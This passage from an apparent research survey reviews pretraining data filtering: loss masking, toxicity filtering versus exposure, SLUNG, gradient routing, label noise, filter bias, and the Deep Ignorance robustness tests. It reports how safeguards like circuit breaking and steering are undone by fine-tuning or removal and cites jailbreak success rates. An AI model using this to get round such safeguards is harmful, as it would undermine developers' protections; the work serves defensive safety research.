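If the developer gives a weight of zero to only some of the continuations of a context, the others share all the probability. Zero weights have their own drawback when the developer masks every continuation. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, and every prediction has the same loss, so the model's predictions there depend on what it learned from other contexts. This may be why the model trained with medical tokens masked gave such a strange answer about botulism.

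### Weights that change a model's internal circuits

The formula describes what an ideal model predicts, but not how a network arrives at its predictions. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) used token weights to influence the mechanisms that form inside a small language model. It targeted the induction circuit, which continues repeated phrases. If a text has mentioned "Lady Ashworth" and "Lady" comes up again, the circuit finds the earlier "Lady" and copies the word that followed it. The parts that copy are called induction heads.

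The researchers first estimated how strongly each training token affected the induction circuit in an existing 3-million-parameter model. They then trained new models of the same design, giving the tokens most closely tied to the circuit a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four models for each weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier and were stronger than with a weight of 1. Models with a weight of 1 typically had one induction head, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. The models trained on the same text about five times, so a moderate amount of repetition did not cancel the effect.

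A weight of zero also changed how the models responded to other patterns, such as numbers and word endings, and led to the highest loss on ordinary text. The researchers did not try a low weight such as 0.1 on the targeted tokens, so the experiment cannot show whether that would only have delayed the circuit. Estimating the effects of the tokens took about 500 times as much computation as training the original model.

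Wang and Murfet's second experiment is closer to Byrd and Lipton's, because the networks could fit every training example. The networks judged whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. Two rules fitted the training strings equally well, one that checks the nesting and one that only counts the opening and closing parentheses and checks that the totals match. Wang and Murfet trained 100 models and tested them on strings such as "))((", which only the nesting rule rejects. The average accuracy was 31%. They then replaced 36,600 of the 200,000 training strings with strings correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. All 100 new models learned the counting rule, and accuracy fell to 0.4%.

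A different replacement raised accuracy to 50%, but not for the reason the researchers had predicted. In both cases they added new strings instead of giving the old ones larger weights. The results are therefore consistent with the fading effect of weights that Byrd and Lipton observed, since a network that can fit all its data may be unaffected by the weights on its examples but still depend on which examples it is trained on.

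## Whether a model must see unwanted material to recognise it

Deleting examples changes a model more reliably than giving them low weights, but it may have a drawback. A model trained without any racist abuse may not recognise it in a user's message, or recognise when a harmless-sounding request leads towards it. A chatbot needs this ability to refuse such messages, and companies also need it when they use language models to moderate what people post.

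*Filtering vs finetuning*, a 2021 blog post, makes an early case for exposure. It points out that people can still ask a model trained without racist documents to defend a racist thesis in an essay, and how well the model does so depends on how it generalises from other essays. The author would rather keep the racist text in pretraining, where the model gains knowledge, and then fine-tune the model to argue against such a thesis. The post compares this, as a "very imperfect analogy", to teaching a child about racism and how to combat it instead of sheltering the child from it. The author expects filtering to work less well as models improve, because a better model can infer what a racist essay should contain without having read one.

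EleutherAI uses a different example, arguing that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help anyone make one, even if it never refuses. Both arguments can be right, because abuse consists mostly of ordinary words and attitudes that a model can pick up almost anywhere, while bomb instructions contain facts that are hard to guess. Evidence about toxic language may therefore not apply to dangerous knowledge.

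### What toxicity filters cost

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how much filtering harms models with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored every document in the web corpus C4 with the Perspective API, a classifier that rates text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). They deleted the documents above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. They also trained one model without the *least* toxic documents.

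The researchers tested recognition by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples of offensive language and then having it classify new ones. They tested toxic output by giving the models prompts likely to lead to toxic text and scoring the continuations with the Perspective API. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all the documents.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text | Answering general questions |
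|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% | +1.7% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | −2.7% |

Filtering weakens recognition, but at thresholds of 0.5 or higher the loss is small compared with the drop in toxic output. The larger loss at 0.3 comes mostly from DynaHate, a set of test examples designed to be difficult for classifiers. On its hardest round the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on Toxigen, another test of hate speech, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Exposure to toxic text therefore seems to matter most for difficult cases.

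The strictest filter also removed 39% of the text, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that having less text to learn from could explain the models' drop on general questions. The loss of text is a weaker explanation for the drop in recognition, because recognition improved when they removed the least toxic documents and when they used a quality filter that discarded more than half of C4.

The same classifier chose the documents and judged the output, so the reductions in toxic output may look somewhat larger than they are. The recognition test came after fine-tuning on labelled examples, which did not fully make up for the missing text. The test doesn't measure whether a chatbot would refuse an abusive request.

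### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text to a fairly clean corpus. They reasoned that a network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They measure this overlap as

entanglement of concept i = largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

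where each v is a direction of length 1 in the network's internal activity. If the entanglement of toxicity is 0.8, pushing the activity one unit away from toxicity also shifts some other concept by 0.8 units. With an entanglement of 0.3, the side effect would be less than half as large.

In a toy experiment, a tiny transformer had to represent twelve patterns in four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as the researchers added examples of them. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen little of it should be harder to detoxify without damaging it.

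In the main experiment, models of about a billion parameters were trained on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25%. The researchers then trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to tell toxic from harmless text using the activity of one part of the network. The model with 25% 4chan posts had probes that were about one percentage point more accurate on average than those of the model with none, and more of its probes were highly accurate.

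The difference was much larger when they tried to make the models less toxic. One method was steering, which shifts the activity of 30 chosen parts of the network away from toxicity while the model writes. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The table below gives toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of prompts from two collections. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, where a higher number means more damage to the model.

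| Training text and treatment | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| With 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| With 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| C4 only, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
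| With 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Before treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone, but after DPO or weak steering it was less toxic, at about the same loss. The advantage was less consistent with stronger steering. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the C4 model, and the 4chan model was then slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the 4chan model was only slightly less toxic, scoring 25.8 against 28.0 on the same prompts. With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. It rose with larger shares but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan.

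The experiment tested one model size and text from one forum, which is too little to support Li and colleagues' claim of a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic text. It also supports adding toxic text more than it supports leaving a filter off, because only a few percent of the text in the web corpora that Mendu and colleagues examined was toxic, and most of that was presumably milder than 4chan. However, a 5% share of 4chan text did help, lowering the RealToxicityPrompts score after DPO from 29.7 to 19.9.

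They also attacked the models with an automated search for prompts that draw out harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests for the model trained on 4chan and 46% for the other. That difference of 15 requests could be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded on about 80% for both. Anyone who downloads the model trained on 4chan can switch the steering off, and without steering it is the more toxic of the two.

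A model can learn about harmful material from rewritten versions of it. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful web pages so that the facts came with an explanation of what was wrong. One page, which showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and gives its reasons. A model trained on such text learns about racist violence and how to respond to it, but it gets fewer examples of how racists write, which a moderator would need to know.

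### Reading risky words without learning to write them

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, try to separate recognising toxic text from producing it. Their method, SLUNG, leaves risky tokens in the text as context but changes the loss on them. If p is the probability that the model gives to a token, the loss is

safe token: −log p

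risky token, masked version: 0

risky token, unlikelihood version: −log(1 − p)

Suppose a forum thread contains an insult, and the next post reads "That was uncalled for". The model never learns to write the insult, but it learns to predict "uncalled for", which it can do better if it represents the insult as something people object to. A model trained with loss masking could still learn something about quinine from the surrounding words in the same way. That learning was unwanted, but SLUNG relies on this effect.

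The unlikelihood version also makes risky tokens less probable. Its loss is 2.3 for a risky token with a probability of 0.9, but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.01. It lowers the network's raw score for a token in proportion to the token's probability, p, whereas the ordinary loss raises the score in proportion to 1 − p. The unlikelihood loss therefore acts mainly on risky tokens to which the model already gives a high probability.

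Wang and colleagues used OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had filtered its training text for toxicity. To save computation, they repeated only the last 4 billion tokens of its training, and replaced about 5% of this text with Reddit documents that had failed the developers' filter. These documents contained 212 million tokens. A classifier sorted their sentences into not toxic (97 million tokens), possibly toxic (81 million) and definitely toxic (34 million).

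The masked version ignored the loss on both toxic groups. The unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic tokens and learned the possibly toxic ones normally, because penalising those as well had made the model slightly worse. For comparison, the researchers trained one model on all the Reddit text with the ordinary loss and another on only its non-toxic sentences. They also tested the original OLMo, which had not been trained on any of this text.

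The SLUNG experiments measured toxic output on 2,000 prompts and tested recognition by using a probe on the model's last layer to pick out toxic comments. The original OLMo was the least toxic and the worst at recognition. Ordinary training on the Reddit text improved recognition but made the output much more toxic. Models trained with either version of SLUNG recognised toxic comments better than the ordinarily trained model and produced far less toxic output. Training on only the non-toxic sentences did not improve recognition, so the benefit came from the toxic text and not from training on Reddit text in general.

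These differences remained after the researchers fine-tuned all the models to follow instructions. In shorter runs with between 20 and 320 million toxic tokens, adding toxic text kept improving the masked model's recognition and made its output only slightly more toxic, so the method reduces that increase but doesn't eliminate it. The experiments cover only the end of training. They also rely on a probe, which shows that the network contains the information, but containing it is easier than using it to refuse a request.

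*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each training token contributes to a model's toxic output, rather than using a classifier to judge whether the token looks toxic. During training, it suppresses the effect of the tokens that contribute most. This made models up to ten times less toxic than ordinary training did, and up to three times less toxic than methods such as DPO did.

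### How unlikelihood hurts harmless text

Penalising toxic tokens also made the model worse at predicting non-toxic text from the same source. Wang and colleagues measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on unseen non-toxic Reddit documents.

| Training | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|
| Original OLMo, no Reddit text | 18.78 |
| Non-toxic sentences only | 17.19 |
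| All Reddit text, ordinary loss | 17.41 |
| SLUNG, masked | 17.14 |
| SLUNG, unlikelihood | 17.91 |

Unlikelihood achieved only a little over half the improvement that masking did. The researchers think the penalty pushes the model away from anything that resembles Reddit, including harmless posts. None of the methods affected the model's predictions on its usual training text, so a developer who checked only the average would miss the damage. Masking is the safer choice where harmless and toxic writing share a style, as they do on most forums.

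### Learning about people without naming them

Wang and colleagues also tested SLUNG on facts, as a stand-in for copyrighted material that a model should know about but not reproduce. They fine-tuned OLMo on answers to questions about invented authors, treating the authors' names as risky and everything else as safe. They then asked the model the questions and had GPT-4o judge its answers.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
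|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| SLUNG, masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| SLUNG, unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model mostly copied names from the questions. The SLUNG models hardly ever wrote the names, and used "she is best known for" instead. They had still learned to connect facts with those names, since they gave about three quarters as many fully correct answers as the model trained with the ordinary loss.

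This result points to a risk for developers who want to keep knowledge out of a model. If a filter masks the name of a poison but misses the sentence describing how to make it, the model may still learn the recipe and connect it to the name when a user types that name. Replacing the name with a placeholder would break that connection.

### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

Developers can filter the training text and still teach the model to refuse. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection filtered its training text, then trained a separate model on safety data and merged that model's behaviour with that of its most capable model. If a model had to see unwanted material to recognise it, filtering should make such safety training less effective.

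Rathi and Radford tested this on their 1.8-billion-parameter models, which had learned little medicine because of filtering. They fine-tuned each model to refuse common health questions in one sentence and to follow general instructions normally. They then gave the models new prompts of both kinds and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused general instructions hardly any more often. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did badly because it refused general instructions almost as often as health questions.

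The problem with document filtering may be due partly to the form of the refusal. When the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few general instructions, and it refused health questions only slightly less often than the unfiltered model did. Token removal still performed much better, so its advantage looks more reliable than the failure of document filtering.

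The filtered models could still recognise medical text. Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell medical tokens from others, and the probes did only slightly worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one. The gap was larger for small models trained with token filtering, but it shrank as the models grew.

### Unfamiliar words and familiar words used badly

These results seem to contradict those on toxicity, but Rathi and Radford argue that the two tasks differ. After token removal, a model has almost never seen words like "botulism", so it only has to learn to refuse when a question contains unfamiliar words. A toxicity filter leaves no such signal, because nearly all the words in a hateful sentence also occur in harmless text. The model has to learn from examples how to judge the way the writer is using them.

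This explanation fits the results for loss masking, where the model does read the medical words and refuses no better than an unfiltered one. It also implies a risk that the experiment didn't test. A model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar might also refuse harmless questions about an obscure hobby or a rare language, because such questions are probably uncommon among general instructions.

The case for exposure is therefore strongest for unwanted *manners* of writing, such as abuse, which Longpre and colleagues, Li and colleagues and the Reddit experiment all studied. The medical experiments are closer to the case of biological or chemical weapons, because medicine also has its own vocabulary. Neither set covers harmful know-how expressed in everyday words, such as how to run a romance scam. A filter could remove much of that know-how, but few of the words would be unfamiliar enough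 to the model to trigger a refusal, so it would probably need to see some examples, or at least descriptions of them.

Even when a subject is technical, a model that has never learned it struggles to make fine distinctions within it. Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers, and the probes did much worse on models trained with token filtering than on unfiltered or document-filtered models. A developer could teach a token-filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about infectious disease while answering questions about neurology. The models in this test had only 61 million parameters, and larger ones may do better, as they did at telling medical text from other text.

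## How accurate the labels must be

Filters, masks and warning tags all depend on labels that separate wanted text from unwanted. Rathi and Radford needed a label for every token, which is harder to get than one for every document. A language model can judge whether a page is about medicine, but they had no obvious source of reliable labels for each token on it.

### Labelling single tokens

They started from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text. In Gemma, for instance, one responds to health information in general and another to research on a single drug. The researchers used these features in four steps:

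1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After dropping unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical features.
2. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it far more strongly than usual (by four standard deviations).
3. They also marked any neighbouring token to which at least one medical feature responded, and repeated this until nothing changed.
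4. They trained a small classifier on 8.2 million of the labelled tokens, half of them medical, and ran it over the whole corpus.

Step 2 requires two features because a broad health feature also responds to biochemistry, which the researchers wanted to keep. Step 3 catches whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", where only the last word is medical by itself. Step 4 saves computation, as it does for document filters.

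The classifier has to read the words on both sides of a token. In "The virus spread to every laptop", only the last word shows that this is a computer virus. An ordinary language model reads from left to right, so its representation of "virus" cannot reflect what comes later. Rathi and Radford therefore trained two small models, one reading forwards and one backwards, and fitted a linear classifier to their combined representations.

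The final version had 224 million parameters and an F1 score of 0.894 on test pages from FineWeb-Edu. ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model that also reads in both directions, scored 0.812 with 395 million parameters. The document classifier scored 0.941 but was a worse filter, because even a correctly labeled document contains many tokens of the other kind. F1 scores can therefore be compared fairly only between classifiers that label the same unit.

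### What a few more errors cost

The classifier disagreed with the feature-based labels on 11% of tokens. To test how label errors affect filtering, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. The first few extra errors weakened the filtering sharply, and later ones weakened it less.

Simple arithmetic shows why a little label noise does so much harm. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of medical tokens. If a tenth of its labels flip, it catches 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The share it misses rises from 10% to 18%, so the model trains on nearly twice as much medical text. The flips also mask nearly another tenth of the harmless tokens.

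A developer with a poor classifier can set a stricter threshold, though this also removes more good text, as described earlier. Rathi and Radford argue that a larger model can make up for much of the removed text. A very strict filter removes nearly all the medical text and much of the rest, but they argue that a large model can learn the wanted subjects from what remains. In their tests, stricter filters gave a better balance between high medical loss and low loss elsewhere as models grew, although every model became somewhat worse at the subjects it was supposed to keep. However, they varied the threshold of their best classifier, so the claim that a poor classifier can also make a good filter is partly extrapolation.

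Strict thresholds are already in use. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that EleutherAI's classifier for hazardous biology had a recall of 98% but a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The filter removed over 8% of the training data.

### Learning from poor labels

Training a token classifier may not require labels for single tokens. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, and gave every token the label of the text around it. A classifier trained on these labels was only slightly worse at picking out medical tokens than one trained on token-level labels. Presumably the errors largely cancel out, because "the" is about as common in medical documents as in others, while "catheter" is more common in medical ones. The resulting filters worked nearly as well, but the gap in performance widened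 as models grew.

The researchers also tested whether a classifier can become more accurate than the one that labeled its training data. They trained weak classifiers on top of a model with 13 million parameters, used them to label new text, and trained the 224-million-parameter classifier on those labels. The larger classifier was more accurate than the weak one at classifying tokens, but consistently less accurate at classifying documents. This is another practical advantage of working with tokens, at least for a subject with as distinctive a vocabulary as medicine.

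### Gradient routing

If a filter misses an unwanted passage, the model trains on it as ordinary text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that can work even when some unwanted passages are missed. The model trains on everything, but text labelled as unwanted can change only certain parameters, which the developer later deletes. In effect, a token's training weight differs across parts of the network.

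Their version for language models adds extra neurons to some layers before training. On labelled text, it blocks or reduces the updates to the original neurons in those layers, so the extra ones do most of the learning. After training, the developer deletes the extra neurons and briefly trains the model on wanted text to repair the damage.

What the network learns from unlabelled text tends to end up in the same extra neurons as what it learns from labelled text on the same subject, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once those neurons predict the subject well, they also lower the loss on unlabelled passages about it. As with inoculation prompting, words that are already probable produce only small gradients, so the rest of the network learns little from them.

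In one demonstration, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's internal activity. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

One experiment compared routing with filtering on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The unwanted stories, a fifth of the total, mentioned trees, forests or woodland. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust method. When some of the unwanted stories had no label, routing removed more of the subject than filtering did. But routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

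In a test on a model with 700 million parameters, researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "genome" and "vaccine", to particular neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. A short repair reduced the increase on ordinary text to 0.03. The increase on virology text was still 0.18 after the researchers retrained the model on two virology examples.

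### A less damaging version

Shilov and colleagues developed a successor, selective gradient masking, which sorts the training text into three groups. The method designates a small share of the network's parameters, and the developer deletes these after training by setting them to zero.

| Text | Designated parameters during prediction | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Active | Designated ones only |
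| Unlabelled | Active | All |
| Confidently labelled as wanted | Switched off | All the others |

The last group teaches the network to work without the designated parameters, which reduces the damage when they disappear.

The researchers first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled total. With a filter, the model would have learned from all 144 million. The share that leaked through fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but these are tiny models. Measurements of the updates showed that unlabelled Spanish text mostly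 changed the designated parameters, which supports the absorption account.

The drawback was that the model learned English more slowly. In a test where only 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the finished model was about as good at English as a filtered model 80% of the way through its training.

They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which assigns topics to whole articles, so an article on medicine could contain unlabelled biology. They compared routing with a weak filter, which dropped biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A negative figure means it would need more.

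| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filters improved general knowledge because the model trained on other articles in place of the dropped ones. Shilov and colleagues emphasise that routing removed more biology than the strict filter and damaged neighbouring subjects less. But the weak filter removed nearly as much biology as either and damaged those subjects far less, so routing is worthwhile only if removing the last few per cent matters. It might matter for weapons but probably would not for most unwanted text.

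A newer method adds a separate removable module for each sensitive subject, so that a company could switch one on for approved users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested it on models with 400 million parameters, with half of all labels missing. On the sensitive subjects, a filtered model had the same loss as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. The model with its modules deleted had the same loss as an ordinary model 60% of the way through. On general text, the figures were 99% for the filtered model and 96% for the model with its modules deleted. Anthropic collaborated on the research, but Roland and colleagues say that the company has not applied the method to its production models. They also do not yet know how the method interacts with later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions.

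### Errors that are not random

In the tests on stories, labels were missing at random. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as slang, rare languages or unusual descriptions of a procedure. If the labelled examples contain nothing similar, the designated parameters may not learn to predict such text, and the rest of the network would then learn it. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question.

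The virology and Wikipedia tests are somewhat reassuring because their labels were systematically incomplete. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) goes further by using monitors with systematic blind spots. It applies routing to small added modules and keeps the original model fixed. Its models have up to 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for ordinary fine-tuning, much larger than in earlier tests, but the paper studies behaviour that a model picks up late in training, not knowledge from pretraining.

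Routing helps with unwanted text that a classifier misses, but does not solve the problem of false alarms. If the classifier mislabels harmless text about a group of people as unwanted, absorption might even make matters worse by drawing unlabelled text about the same group into the parameters that the developer deletes. Shilov and colleagues varied the rate of false alarms but spread them randomly over the wanted text, so they did not test this case.

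### Whose text the filters remove

False alarms affect some groups more than others. OpenAI's image filters removed more pictures of women than of men, and text filters can have similar biases. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited two word lists and two classifiers on English sentences from Common Crawl that mention gender or place of origin. One of the word lists was the list of sexual words that C4's developers had used. The table shows the share of sentences that each word list flagged.

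| People mentioned | C4's word list | List of slurs |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 76.8% | 3.5% |
| Cisgender (not transgender) | 48.5% | 5.7% |

C4's list also flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men.

The audit calculated these percentages only over sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they do not give the chance that a filter removes any given sentence about a transgender person. They show that C4's list accounts for more of the flags on some groups than on others. The audit concludes that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups, but the list of slurs showed the opposite pattern for transgender people. The filters differ even more on Central Americans. Of the flagged sentences about this group, C4's list flagged 99.3%, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%. Many of these sentences may share a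 sexual term, for example because they come from adult websites.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the rate of false alarms is probably lower in ordinary text. One classifier wrongly flagged a plain description of how doctors examine warts, and all four filters missed an advertisement for cannabis sweets.

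Filters can also remove text *by* minority groups. Stranisci and colleagues cite *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, which found that word lists like C4's suppress non-pornographic writing by queer people and sex educators. They also cite Dorn and others (2024), who found that systems for detecting harmful speech perform worst on text by the communities they are meant to protect. Other work in the audit describes how such systems wrongly flag queer writers' reclaimed slurs as abuse. A model trained on the remaining text would have fewer examples of how these people describe themselves.

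Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish how often each word list flags text about different groups. This would take little work compared with training a model, and developers could do it before discarding any text. Publishing these rates would not settle which flags are mistakes, since even the two students disagreed on about 15% of the sentences.

### Text about a subject and text that teaches it

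Even filtering with perfect labels might not remove an ability. Rathi and Radford's classifier identifies text about medicine, but their goal is to filter out text that makes a model better at medicine. A list of hospital addresses is medical text that teaches almost no medicine. A chemistry lesson on which substances dissolve in fat contains no medical words, but it could help a model work out how the body absorbs a drug. The large effects of their filters suggest that the two kinds of text mostly overlap, at least for medicine and for small models.

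The overlap may be smaller for weapons. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed for biological weapons, so a model might learn enough from ordinary sources even if a filter removed every page on weapons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says the evidence so far favours filters that cover a whole scientific field over those that cover a niche topic. It also cites research in which models inferred facts from indirect evidence in their training data. A filter that searches for explicit statements would miss that evidence.

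Rathi and Radford suggest choosing text by its measured influence on an ability instead of by its topic. *IF-GUIDE* already does this for toxic language, but estimating influence can take far more computation than training the model, as it did for Wang and Murfet.

### When no abler labeller exists

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, can easily recognise medical text for a model with 1.8 billion parameters. But a company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data, so Rathi and Radford want to know how much computation a labeller needs relative to the model trained on its labels.

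The gap may matter less than it seems, because recognising a subject is easier than mastering it. Their final classifier had an eighth as many parameters as their largest model, and last year's best model could probably identify virology papers in the training data for next year's. The difficult cases are texts that only a more capable model could recognise as dangerous, such as one describing a technique from an unrelated field that solves a problem in making a weapon. Gradient routing needs fewer labels, because the model's own representations partly sort the text. But absorption depends on similarity to the labelled text, so such a technique would probably end up in the parameters that the developer keeps.

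## Whether what was left out can be put back

Even if a filter works perfectly, the text it removes usually still exists elsewhere, and someone who downloads the model can fine-tune it on that text or paste the missing facts into a prompt. A company can watch for such attempts if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concedes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult.

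### The Deep Ignorance models

For the *Deep Ignorance* project, EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on all the text. For a second, the researchers dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. This removed about 8% of the main corpus and 9% of a smaller, better-written set that they saved for the end of training. For a third, they ran a classifier on the flagged documents in the smaller set and restored those it labeled harmless, which reduced the share removed from that set to 5%. They repeated a little of the remaining text so that the filtered models also trained on 550 billion tokens.

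The researchers tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-relevant knowledge. They first had to revise the test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second version that hides the choices and compares the probability the model gives each answer.

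On the second version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied to a finished model that scrambles the internal activity harmful text produces.

Scores did not drop noticeably on common-sense and reading tests or on the 53 MMLU subjects that have little to do with biology. The researchers limit their claim of no loss to unrelated subjects. More than half of what their classifier flagged was harmless, so any damage would probably be greatest in ordinary biology.

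### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers related to the test, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, even though the articles had nothing to do with dangerous biology. It left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is probably because methods like circuit breaking leave the knowledge in the model and only weakly suppress its use, so almost any later training can disrupt the suppression. A filtered model has little hidden knowledge to uncover, so it has to learn the subject.

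EleutherAI acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not very much. The 305 million tokens are 0.06% of the models' original training text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing time for one such run costs less than $100.

Finding suitable text for fine-tuning may be harder than paying for the computation. The papers used for fine-tuning came from the WMDP project, which spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and WMDP is a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge of how to make real weapons. Collecting text on real weapons would take rarer expertise. But nobody has measured how good the text has to be, so it is hard to quantify how much protection this difficulty provides.

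The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the model falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers to include errors, then mixed the altered papers into the last stage of training. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the altered papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the test.

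### Facts in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using facts it is given. EleutherAI wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts would find hard to answer unaided but easy with the summary of a particular paper. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when the summary was in the prompt.

Models with circuit breaking did badly even when the answer was in the prompt, so the two methods complement each other. Combining them also protected better against prompts containing worked examples. But no combination worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary.

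This is a serious limitation for models that can search the web, and it fits Anthropic's expectation that models will depend less on what they have memorised. But the researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model. The model would then add less, though it might still help a reader who could not understand the paper alone.

### Knowledge and tendencies

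Filtering also seems to have a lasting effect only on some kinds of unwanted material. EleutherAI attacked the models of Maini and colleagues, who had filtered or rewritten harmful web pages in the training data. Filtered variants did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. EleutherAI's researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request.

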